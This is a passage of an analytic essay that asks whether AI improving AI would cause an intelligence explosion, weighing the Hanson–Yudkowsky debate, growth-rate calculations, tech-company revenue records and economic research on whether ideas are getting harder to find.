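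A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) calculates how intelligence would grow if designing machines had the same diminishing returns as chess. Intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after a time T it would reach a level roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely more than linear. Between year 10 and year 100 it would grow about twentyfold, compared with tenfold for a straight line. According to the post, this kind of diminishing return is very plausible for machine design, though nobody can be sure.

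The chess evidence depends on the rating scale. A straight line on the logarithmic Elo scale means exponential growth in strength, because the odds of winning rise tenfold every 400 points. Gwern gives an example from 2016, when the best chess program was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. That gap implies that the program would take about 94% of the points in single games and win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. The survey shows that extra computing yields smaller gains on the usual scales than people might hope, but not whether those scales track the ability to design better AI.

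### The argument in steps

Naam, Vinding, Chollet and Thorstad emphasise different evidence, but they share an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Companies, research fields and economies are self-improving systems, because what they produce raises their ability to produce more.
2. Apart from the effect of growing outside inputs, their percentage growth has held steady or fallen as they grew.
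3. This happened because further improvements became harder to find and because some inputs could not keep up with the rest.
4. AI that builds AI is a system of the same kind, and the same causes will act on it.
5. Therefore its percentage growth will probably hold steady or fall too.

The induction goes from the past cases in the second step to the new case in the fifth, and the fourth step justifies it. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the simplest version, arguing that since the Earth still exists in its current form, every recursive process in its history must have reached some limit. The article grants that AI could be the first exception. But a process can go very far before it reaches a limit. The growth of photosynthetic bacteria also stopped eventually, but only after they had filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

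The third step strengthens the induction by giving a cause, which can carry over to cases that look quite different. Giving a cause also makes the argument easier to test, since economists can try to measure how much harder new ideas are getting to find against how fast research effort is growing.

The world economy, the largest system of all, may be an exception to the second step. Vinding concedes that it has sped up sharply at times. If its own feedback caused that, the generalisation fails for the system he says the question comes down to. He could still argue that the conditions for such a speedup have passed, but that would be a claim about the present economy, not a general rule about self-improving systems.

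Even if self-improving systems do slow down as they grow, they could still cause very large changes. Gwern notes that extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns across the animal kingdom. A person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat (86 billion compared with 760 million) and is nowhere near 113 times better at many tasks, yet people took over the planet. AI whose growth slowed in percentage terms could do something similar if it slowed only after passing human ability.

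### Whether a company is a superintelligence

One objection to Naam is that Intel is not a superintelligence, so we can't learn anything about one from Intel's failure to undergo an intelligence explosion. Scott Alexander's 2015 blog post *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* and Yudkowsky's writing on corporations are part of this dispute. A company can divide a task among thousands of people and have them check one another's work, but each of them still thinks at human speed. A difficult idea also still has to occur to somebody, which is why a company could not match a chess grandmaster by hiring more average players.

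In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky uses an air conditioner to illustrate the kind of gap he means. Someone in 1517 who saw its design would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. Intel designs chips that none of its engineers could design alone, but some engineer there understands each part. Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, provided that the whole pursues its goals coherently. Companies manage this only in part, since departments compete and employees have aims of their own.

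Naam is serious when he calls corporations superhuman intelligences, and he doubts that the first AI smarter than a person would match the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work went into it. Hertling's point about copying weakens that second claim. He estimates that the world has hundreds or low thousands of very strong chess players, while millions of computers or more can run the best chess software. Even if one AI were no match for the organisation that made it, the organisation could soon run a great many copies.

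Naam can reply that his argument does not depend on superintelligence. The first step above requires only that a system's output raise its ability to produce more, and Intel plainly meets that condition. The objection does defeat the stronger claim that Intel's history shows superhuman intelligence is not enough for an explosion, but it does not defeat the weaker claim that self-improvement is not enough.

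The modest claim has a drawback, however. A looser definition of self-improvement includes more past cases, but those cases have less in common with AI that does its own research. For example, each generation of chips gave Intel's engineers faster computers, but the engineers themselves didn't think any faster.

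## The view that past loops say little because human researchers stayed the same

The engineers' brains were the one part of Intel's loop that never improved. Yudkowsky extends the point to all past technology, which came from brains of roughly 1,250 cubic centimetres with the same general wiring.

AI that does research would not stay the same as human researchers have, because its makers, or the AI itself, could improve it directly. If that matters as much as Yudkowsky thinks, the slow growth of past systems shows only how a loop behaves when its most important part can't change.

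### How much human brains slow research

Chollet rejected the premise in his 2017 essay, arguing that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI because people's problem-solving ability lies mostly in their shared tools, which improve all the time. In a reply published that year by MIRI, his research institute, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster in a virtual environment, where they can use computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI progress might become only 50 times faster, because the researchers would still have to wait for their programs and would choose smaller experiments. In his view, giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would instead speed up progress at most fivefold.

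Both numbers are guesses, but they give an idea of how much it could matter that human researchers didn't get faster. A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings. If each doubling brings the same percentage benefit, doubling the speed of computers alone, as past chip makers did, makes research about 17% faster. Doubling the speed of brains alone makes it 48% faster. Researchers who ran on the chips would get both benefits, making their research 74% faster if the two effects multiply.

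Yudkowsky also objects to Chollet's broad definition of self-improvement, which covers military empires and personal investments. He replies that if any positive feedback loop counts, a nuclear weapon does too, and that some loops run much faster than others. He rejects the claim that such systems improve only linearly, because world output has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames bureaucracy and the limits of human minds. Every new scientist has to learn the field from scratch, whereas software's knowledge can be copied. He doesn't measure how much of the slowdown this explains. If science slowed mainly because the easy discoveries were gone, copying knowledge would help much less.

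His main example of a machine without these limits is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. He sees no strong reason why a more general program couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning. One possible reason it couldn't is that a Go program gets the result as soon as a game ends, while someone with a new idea for an AI system has to train the system before finding out whether the idea works.

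### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Yudkowsky had defended his view nine years earlier against a historical case that seemed to contradict it. He argued with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden burst of self-improvement.

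Hanson began with tools that help people improve other tools. Tool A may help improve B, B may help improve C, and C may help improve A. When the cycle is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, the whole set can improve very quickly. Hanson thinks such bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to spend millions on pushing a set of tools through such a burst. It would sell a few minor patents but otherwise keep its improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It would emerge only when its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence could convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

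The nearest real case Hanson knew was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people think, and so help them build better tools. His team did much of this, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought it had an ideal start for a takeoff. Instead, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

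In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky answered that the tools helped with too little of the intellectual work. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into fighting the typewriter, then cutting and pasting text on a screen would make writers only 2% more productive, not the 20% he expected. The hard part of writing is thinking of good arguments and sentences, which a word processor does little to help with, and inventing better computers is similar. Yudkowsky compares Engelbart's tools to a compiler run on its own code. The compiler may become 50% faster, but it gets no better at finding further improvements, so the gain comes only once.

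Engelbart's team was also tiny compared with the rest of the computer industry, and it depended on others for its chips and electricity. Yudkowsky calculates that if a group produces only 1% of the advances it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its progress by 0.5%. He doubts that making its own chips and power would have saved the project, because using computers to make computers gave too small an advantage.

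Engelbart's failure has other possible causes. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) relays a common explanation from the computer scientist Alan Kay, who said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin and "most people don't want to learn the violin". This could explain why the public preferred computers that were easier to use, but not why Engelbart's team, who had learned to use his system, failed to speed up.

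A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Engelbart had more or less succeeded. The reader wrote that modern computers, the internet and Google amount to an UberTool, and that nobody could place two billion transistors on a chip without them. Yudkowsky had already granted that the mouse spread around the world, but slowly, as part of ordinary economic growth.

### Whether one project could outrun the rest

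Hanson draws a different lesson from Engelbart. In Overcoming Bias' *Friendly Teams*, written before Yudkowsky's answer, he argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Hanson still held this position in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he said that most of the value in tools lies in specialised ones and that intelligence will probably also advance through many little things, in which case no single improvement would put one company far ahead.

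The day after Yudkowsky's post, Hanson posted excerpts from his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*. In it, he argues that futurists expect future technologies to be far more self-sufficient than anything in a modern economy. For example, many imagine independent colonies in space, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one.

On the same day, Yudkowsky published *Total Nano Domination*, a sequel to his Engelbart post. He argued that a group's independence depends on how much of its own supply chain it contains. He described a race between teams whose researchers are simulated human brains running at 10,000 times human speed. A team that gained a 50% speed improvement 50 minutes before its rivals would have almost a year of its researchers' time to look for the next one. He didn't expect this future, but used it to show that small leads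 matter more when a project can do everything itself. With today's technology, a team that makes a 50% improvement in a laboratory has to wait for somebody to build a factory.

Hanson's argument is about whether one project would pull ahead, which is separate from how fast the whole field would move. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the "local" explosion he doubts, in which a small team with a single AI system finds one big innovation in AI software. If a thousand companies each used AI researchers to find a few small improvements, AI would be improving AI across the industry without any company dominating. Hanson expects very fast growth of this kind. He has forecast that an economy run by simulated human brains would double in a month to a year, compared with about 15 years now.

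### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's simplest example of a loop in which the researchers also change came from a conversation with Kurzweil. Kurzweil's chart showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace until a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace should stay the same once such machines existed. If engineers who think at a constant speed can double computing speed every 18 months, engineers who think faster should need less time.

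Suppose the researchers run on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling, which still takes 18 months of their own time, takes 9 calendar months. The third takes 4.5 months and the fourth 2.25. The intervals add up to 36 months, at which point the formula gives infinite speed. The feedback exponent p is 2 in this case.

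This calculation implicitly assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research. Moore's law doesn't support that assumption, because chip makers kept adding staff and money, and their computers kept getting better. If doublings still took 18 months, each must have needed more research than the last. If the research needed rises by a factor of m from one doubling to the next, each interval is m/2 times as long as the one before.

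| Value of m | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 72 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | no limit |
| 3 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | no limit |

Doublings keep getting shorter as long as m is below 2, which is equivalent to returns to research above 1. Kurzweil suggested to Yudkowsky that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them, which would make m exactly 2. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites implies an m of only about 1.10 to 1.15, so rising difficulty alone would delay the infinity by a few months.

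Other obstacles are more serious. Yudkowsky himself no longer thinks that Moore's law will play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. Processors have barely become faster at carrying out steps one after another since 2004, so newer chips would mostly allow more researchers to run at once, and these researchers would duplicate some of one another's work. Chips also come from factories, and faster thinking doesn't speed up physical steps in construction, such as waiting for concrete to set. If 6 of the first 18 months go into building a factory, the intervals between doublings become 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months and never fall below 6. Growth ends up exponential and three times as fast as before, but it never becomes infinite. For this reason, Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to rewrite its software or spread to existing computers before waiting for new ones.

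Experiments could hold up fast thinkers in the same way. Yudkowsky concedes that doubling the speed at which astronomers think might not speed up astronomy much, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. But most laboratories close at night, and he takes this as a sign that thinking limits progress in most fields more than instruments do. AI training runs continue overnight, so by that test AI research looks more like astronomy.

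### Hertling's reply to Naam

Hertling agrees with Naam that AI won't leap past people within weeks, but he thinks cheaper computing would cause an upheaval even if AI never designs a chip. Naam had conceded that a supercomputer able to simulate a human brain at full speed should be on the market by roughly 2035 to 2040, and that faster computers would then speed up the simulation. If computing power grows as Hertling assumes, then 20 years after the first AI, the same number of computers that ran it could run 10,000 copies, or one copy up to 10,000 times as fast. He calls this a soft takeoff, in which a single AI becomes a civilisation of AIs within two decades.

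Hertling also expected self-improvement to be slow because tests take time, but cheaper computing would shorten the tests too. In his example, a round of improvement takes 1.4 years. With computers 10,000 times as powerful, it would take a little over an hour, although a more complex AI might need longer tests.

All of this chip improvement comes from outside the AI's own loop, since Hertling assumes that Moore's law continues by itself. He gives good reason to think AI could transform the world even if each successor were only slightly better designed than the last, as Naam expects. But his soft takeoff would happen whether or not AI progress sped up further AI progress, so we can learn little about p from it.

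### From a missing obstacle to an explosion

The fixed-researcher argument can explain why past loops did not explode, but it doesn't show that a loop without human researchers would explode. Past loops may have been limited both by human brains that never improved and by ideas that kept getting harder to find, and AI researchers would remove only the first limit.

Yudkowsky tries to fill this gap with an argument about difficulty. He claims that any regular rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would also have prevented human engineers from improving chips exponentially, which they did. This would follow if the engineers' research effort had stayed constant. But with m at 3, companies could have kept up 18-month doublings by tripling their research each time, while researchers running on the chips they designed would still have slowed down. Yudkowsky also mentions that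 computing power doubled faster than the investment needed to improve it, which rules out such a high m. That is good evidence about chips, but nobody has a comparable figure for designing minds.

Yudkowsky also appeals to human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to turn *Homo erectus* into modern humans as it took to turn the smaller-brained *Australopithecus* into *Homo erectus*. He argues that if a process of roughly constant skill made steady gains, a mind that used its growing intelligence to improve itself should improve at an increasing rate. Unlike the history of technology, this comparison involves better brains. But selection favors survival and reproduction, and a brain that is twice as useful for those may not be twice as good at computer science. Yudkowsky admits that the gains are hard to quantify and that selection for intelligence was probably getting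 stronger.

Hanson distrusts such arguments because they depend on abstractions, such as the difficulty of building a mind, that nobody has tested on familiar cases. He prefers to extend curves that people can measure. Yudkowsky answers with a lesson from the economist Robert Lucas. Past data showed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but when the American central bank tried to exploit it by letting inflation rise, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. A growth curve that depends on human researchers could shift in the same way once machines replace them. That is a good reason not to trust the old curve, but we can't infer from it whether the new one would be steeper or flatter.

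### What should happen as the human share falls

If human researchers held back past loops, better AI should speed up research only modestly while people still do much of the work, and much more as their share approaches zero. Suppose each gain in AI would lead to another gain 1.2 times as large if all progress depended on AI. If only half of it does, the next gain is 0.6 times as large, and later gains shrink toward zero. Gains start to sustain themselves when AI's share exceeds about 83%. If the factor were 0.9 instead of 1.2, they would shrink toward zero even with no people involved. The share of progress that depends on AI can be much smaller than the share of code that AI writes.

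Yudkowsky expects the change to be abrupt. He thinks a self-improving AI will either stall without outside help or break through into very fast growth, and that few systems will improve slowly and steadily for long. Tyler expects a smooth handover, and the skeptics expect AI's gains to keep shrinking even after it has taken over the research. The clearest evidence against Yudkowsky would be a period in which AI did nearly all the research, had plenty of computing power for experiments, and still made progress no faster than people had. Slow growth before then would not refute him, because his argument implies it too.

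## Whether companies that improve their own tools grow faster

Nobody can yet observe AI that does nearly all of its own research, but companies have been improving their own tools for decades, and many publish their financial results. In 2010, Naam used Intel and Google to argue that such companies grow by smaller percentages as they get larger. Nvidia, then a mid-sized maker of graphics chips, is now the leading supplier of AI chips, and it has grown faster as a very large company than it did before.

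### Four revenue records

Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and Alphabet all use computers to improve computing. Intel and Nvidia design chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips that other companies design, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, runs its business on software and data centres it builds itself. The table gives their average annual revenue growth, calculated from annual reports and results and, for Intel in 2020, from the compiled accounts in InvestCroc's *Intel Corporation*.

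| Period | Intel | Alphabet | TSMC | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 70% | – | – | – |
| 1980–1990 | 16% | – | – | – |
| 1990–2000 | 24% | – | – | – |
| 2000–2010 | 3% | 53% (from 2003) | 10% | 17% |
| 2010–2020 | 6% | 20% | 12% | 17% |
| 2020–2025 | −7% | 17% | 23% | 67% |

TSMC's figures are in Taiwan dollars, and Nvidia's financial years end in the following January.

Alphabet fits Naam's pattern best. Its revenue grew 118% in 2004 and 92% in 2005, according to Google's *10-K* for 2005. In that filing, the company warned investors to expect slower growth because of competition and "the difficulty of maintaining growth rates as our revenues increase". The costs in Google's *Form 10-K* for 2010 imply revenue of about $29 billion that year, almost five times the 2005 figure. Growth has since slowed much less sharply. Comparing 2003–2010 with the following decade gives a feedback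 exponent of about 0.65, while comparing that decade with the next five years gives about 0.9.

Intel's record is far less regular. The company grew faster in the 1990s than in the 1980s, although it began the decade more than four times as large. In 1993, when Intel was ten times its 1980 size, revenue rose 50%, according to the ten-year summary in its *Exhibit 13*. The reasons Intel gave for its good and bad years had little to do with its size or its own tools. Growth fell from 65% in 1979 to 29% in 1980, which Intel blamed on a sluggish economy. Revenue shrank 16% in 1985 because, Intel said, customers had over-ordered and had too much stock. Intel credited the 51% rise in 1987 to a new generation of desktop computers that used its processors.

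Intel's growth slowed sharply after 2000. Intel's *2010 Annual Report* lists revenue of $43.6 billion, only 29% more than ten years earlier. Intel reported $52.9 billion for 2025, less than in 2011, although the sale of part of the business accounts for some of the recent fall.

TSMC is an exception to this pattern. Its revenue rose 23-fold between 2000 and 2025, and its growth rate increased in each period. The comparison that gave 0.65 and 0.9 for Alphabet gives about 1.2 and then 1.5 for TSMC, so at face value its revenue has grown hyperbolically for 25 years. Growth probably sped up because smartphone makers needed far more chips in the 2010s and AI companies needed even more in the 2020s.

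### Nvidia's acceleration

Nvidia grew 17% a year for two decades. Its revenue hardly changed in the year to January 2023, then more than doubled in each of the next two years, reaching $130.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). Growth has picked up since the following year, when it dropped to 65% (Nvidia, 2026) and the company seemed to be slowing with size. Revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier (Nvidia, *Quarterly Results*, 2026), and Nvidia reported a 103% rise, to $115.8 billion, for the quarter to October. The company forecasts about $130 billion for the next quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026), which would bring the year's total to roughly $424 billion, 96% more than the year before.

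Nvidia's quarterly figures look less explosive than its annual ones. In each of the last four quarters, revenue grew 18% to 20% from the previous quarter, which is close to plain exponential growth with a doubling time of about a year. So far, Nvidia has moved from a slow growth rate to a much faster one, but its doubling times have not kept shrinking.

Better tools probably didn't cause the jump. Nvidia designed its chips on ever faster computers throughout its years of 17% growth, and Intel did the same while its revenue shrank. Nvidia's customers changed much more than its methods did. Data centres now supply about 93% of its revenue, and in Fortune (2026) Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, attributes demand to AI agents. He argues that AI companies can't sell their services without computing power, so their spending on chips brings them revenue.

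Huang's account suggests a larger loop, in which AI companies buy chips, use them to build better AI, earn more from it and buy more chips. Nvidia's sales might then be evidence of feedback across the industry, even if they are poor evidence of feedback inside Nvidia. But much of the money comes from outside the loop. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the company's latest quarterly rate. Commitments on that scale depend on investors and on sales that Anthropic has yet to make. Chip sales can therefore rise quickly because people expect AI to improve itself, even if it doesn't.

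### Research on firms in general

Four famous companies make a poor sample because they are famous for having grown. Economists have studied the question in much larger groups of firms, usually starting from Gibrat's law, which the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931. Under this law, a firm's expected percentage growth does not depend on its size, so a firm with a thousand employees is as likely to grow 10% as a firm with ten. In other words, p is 1 for the average firm, though luck also has a large effect on growth.

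The law holds better for large firms than for small ones. *The Relationship Between Firm Size and Firm Growth in the US Manufacturing Sector* (Hall, 1987) tested it on publicly traded manufacturers in the 1970s and early 1980s, and found weak evidence against it among the smaller firms, which grew somewhat faster than the law implies, and none among the larger ones. Naam's examples are all very large companies, the group for which Hall's results least support a general slowdown with size.

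John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda (2013) went further in *Who Creates Jobs? Small versus Large versus Young*. They used Census Bureau records that cover nearly all private employers in the United States and follow each firm from its first year. Small firms appeared to grow faster partly because some were larger firms recovering from temporary setbacks. If a firm with 100 employees drops to 80 and then recovers, its recovery counts as 25% growth by a smaller firm. Young firms are also mostly small. Once the economists compared firms of the same age, they found no systematic relationship between size and employment growth.

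Growth depended heavily on a firm's age. Start-ups had about 3% of all jobs but accounted for almost 20% of the jobs created each year. Closures eliminated about 40% of the jobs in a new group of start-ups within five years, but the young firms that survived grew quickly. Google's growth may therefore have slowed because the company got older and had fewer customers left to win, rather than because of its size. An AI system could become very large while still young, so the usual slowdown of firms is a weak guide to when its growth would slow.

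The physicist Geoffrey West and his co-authors think size itself slows a company's growth. In *Scale* (2017), West compares nearly 29,000 American public companies and finds that measures such as profits and assets rise with roughly the 0.9 power of the number of employees. A company with twice the staff therefore has only about 1.87 times as much of each. If growth depends on profits that scale this way, a company's percentage growth rate falls by about 7% each time its staff doubles. West also finds that large, mature companies have stopped growing once he adjusts for inflation and the expansion of the market. Like Naam, he blames administration, which takes up more of a company's effort as it grows.

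Cities show the opposite pattern. West and his colleagues found that wages and patents rise with about the 1.15 power of a city's population, so being large does not necessarily make a system less productive. Neither number directly measures p, because West mostly compares large companies or cities with small ones at a given time, and a small company is not simply a large company at an earlier stage.

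Companies also tend to disappear before a long-run trend can have much effect. Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton and colleagues, including West, followed more than 25,000 North American public companies from 1950 to 2009 in *The Mortality of Companies* (2015). In every business sector, about half the companies in any group disappeared within a decade, and older companies were no less likely to disappear than young ones. Many merged with or sold themselves to other companies, so their technology often outlived them. A company's record can therefore end while the improvement it contributed to continues elsewhere.

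None of these studies compares firms that improve their own tools with firms that don't. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues, comes closer. It uses employees' résumés to measure how many AI specialists American public companies hired between 2010 and 2018. Companies whose AI workforce grew by one standard deviation more than average had about 20% more sales growth over the eight years, or a little over 2% a year, and the effect was concentrated in larger firms. The gain came mainly from new products, and there was no sign that companies had become ever faster at improving themselves. Investment in AI seems to help companies grow, but other influences on revenue can easily hide an effect of this size.

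### The AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI use the AI they sell to help build their next models, so they resemble the disputed case more closely than Intel does. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as making recursive self-improvement the core of the company's business plan.

Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, Nolan reports. Quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. These figures imply first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion. The doubling time was therefore about 3.4 months over the autumn and winter, 2.3 months in the spring and 5.4 months in the summer. An analyst who estimated p from the figures up to June would have got about 1.35, well inside the explosive range. Three more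 months of data would have lowered the estimate to about −0.3, which means that even the dollar gains shrank as revenue rose. Quarterly revenue increased by about $6.8 billion in the spring and $5.4 billion in the summer.

Price cuts explain little of this slowdown. New model versions and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, and without them growth would have been about 52%. Computing power may have mattered more, because Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term capacity. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Accounting choices also affect reported revenue. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic records sales through cloud companies "gross", counting the customer's full payment, including the cloud company's share.

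Even after slowing, Anthropic was growing far faster than Google ever did at a similar size. Google's revenue rose 22% in the last quarter of 2005, to $1.9 billion. Anthropic had nine times that revenue, without adjusting for inflation, and more than twice the growth rate.

OpenAI slowed more abruptly. Its revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). But it ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The *Journal*'s sources said revenue stalled because customers responded poorly to the new GPT-6.2 model and did not increase their spending.

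These numbers need more caution than Anthropic's, because OpenAI is a private company and the sources were anonymous. An annualised figure projects a year's revenue from a short period, sometimes a single day. Forlini adds that OpenAI's business customers were spending at twice the earlier rate by the end of the third quarter, and that Google's newest model was taking market share. Two flat months can therefore reflect customers' preference for a rival's model. We can't tell from them whether OpenAI's research sped up or slowed down, and if its customers moved to Google or Anthropic, the AI industry as a whole kept their business.

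### Why revenue is a weak measure of self-improvement

A company's revenue can't exceed what customers spend in its market. Suppose a firm has 10% of a market that grows 5% a year, and the firm itself grows 40% a year. Its share rises by a third each year and reaches 100% after eight years. From then on its revenue can grow only 5% a year, however quickly its engineers improve their tools. A firm that started with 1% of the market would reach the same limit after 16 years. Anyone who estimated p from the firm's accounts would see exponential growth followed by a sudden slowdown, and might wrongly conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

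A firm can escape this limit by entering new markets or expanding its own, as Nvidia did when its graphics chips turned out to suit AI. But the new limit also depends on what customers want, so the higher growth rate is no better a measure of how well the firm improves itself than the old one.

Competition also makes improvement harder to see in a company's growth. If one chip maker finds a way to design chips in half the time, it may win customers from its rivals until they copy the method. Then every firm designs faster and none has an advantage. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept about 2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

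Intel shows how much improvement can be missing from a company's accounts in this way. Between 1991 and 2000 its revenue rose from $4.8 billion to $33.7 billion and its workforce from 24,600 to 86,100, so revenue per employee doubled. Over the same nine years, the number of transistors on a chip that followed Moore's law, doubling every two years, would have grown about 23-fold. In the following decade Intel's revenue rose 29%, while Moore's law implies a 32-fold gain in transistors. Buyers got most of the benefit because they paid similar prices for much better chips.

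Revenue can also overstate technological progress. It can rise when a company buys a competitor, raises its prices or benefits from a boom among its customers, even if the company's products and methods stay the same. Neither TSMC's apparent exponent of 1.5 nor Intel's falling revenue measures how much either company's technology improved.

Company accounts can still refute two general claims. Better tools alone do not make a company's growth accelerate, since Intel has had them throughout its history, and size alone does not force growth to slow, given the records of TSMC and Nvidia. But the accounts cannot be used to estimate the exponent for capability. Suppose an AI company's models double in ability after 12 months, then after 8 and then after 5, while the price of a given level of ability halves each time. If customers' budgets stayed the same, the company's revenue would be flat during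 an intelligence explosion. Its revenue could also double on the same schedule without any improvement in the models, if enough new customers signed up. Measuring the loop requires a record of the technology and of the research effort that went into it.

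## Whether research gets harder faster than tools improve

Economists have compiled such records for several technologies. The most influential are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), Thorstad's source for the eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares research effort with progress in chips, crops, medicine, listed companies and the American economy, and finds that in almost every case, each researcher now adds a smaller percentage improvement than before. Skeptics cite this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but the figures for chips support the case for one at least as well.

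### How to measure effort and progress

Research productivity is a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. Companies publish their research spending more often than their number of researchers. In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) therefore estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If a company's research budget doubles from $10 million to $20 million while that average income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, its effort stays at 200 researchers. Less talented researchers usually earn less, so they add less to measured effort. Spending on laboratory equipment counts as if it had paid for more researchers.

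The economists define one idea as whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so a field in which 200 people produce 5% growth every year has constant research productivity. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions why exponential growth should be the benchmark. The benchmark suits the present question because the dispute about an intelligence explosion is about whether percentage growth rises or falls.

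### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doublings

Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 35% growth a year with continuous compounding. To measure the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate the share spent on semiconductors. Adjusted for wages, this total rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. With constant research productivity, 18 times the effort would have made chips improve 18 times as fast. Chips kept improving at the same rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

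Research productivity fell even though better tools should have raised it. By Moore's law, a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, and engineers designed each generation on computers that contained the last. Effort is measured in money, not computing power, so most of the help from faster computers should have shown up as higher productivity per researcher. While people did the research, the remaining problems got harder faster than the tools got more helpful.

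The decline gives a β of 6.8/35, or about 0.2, if researchers don't duplicate one another's work. With a fixed research effort, p would have been 0.8. If the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three million-fold, and their growth rate would have dropped from 35% a year to 9%.

The eighteenfold figure depends on whose research counts. Other industry-wide measures give falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold. For Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, and a post on the blog Nintil raises the possibility that some companies got worse at research while ideas stayed as easy to find. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its figure partly reflects its growth from a start-up into a giant. The industry totals are a better guide because they include the established companies that Intel later overtook.

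### If the chips did the research

The ratio of the same two growth rates gives the returns to research, r. Transistor counts doubled 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, so r is about 5. Each doubling of transistor counts therefore needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before.

Such a small rise would barely slow Yudkowsky's imagined researchers, who run on the chips they design. If twice as many transistors did twice as much research, each doubling would take about 57% as long as the one before. The exponent p is 1.8 in this loop, compared with 0.8 for a fixed staff of engineers working on the same chips, and the difference comes entirely from who does the research.

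The eighteenfold fall is therefore weak evidence against an explosion. It is large because the industry went through more than 21 doublings, each only slightly harder than the last. Bloom and colleagues similarly find weaker diminishing returns in chips than in the economy as a whole, and they attribute the rapid fall in chip research productivity to the rapid growth of research effort. That effort kept growing because demand for better chips was strong enough to keep funding it.

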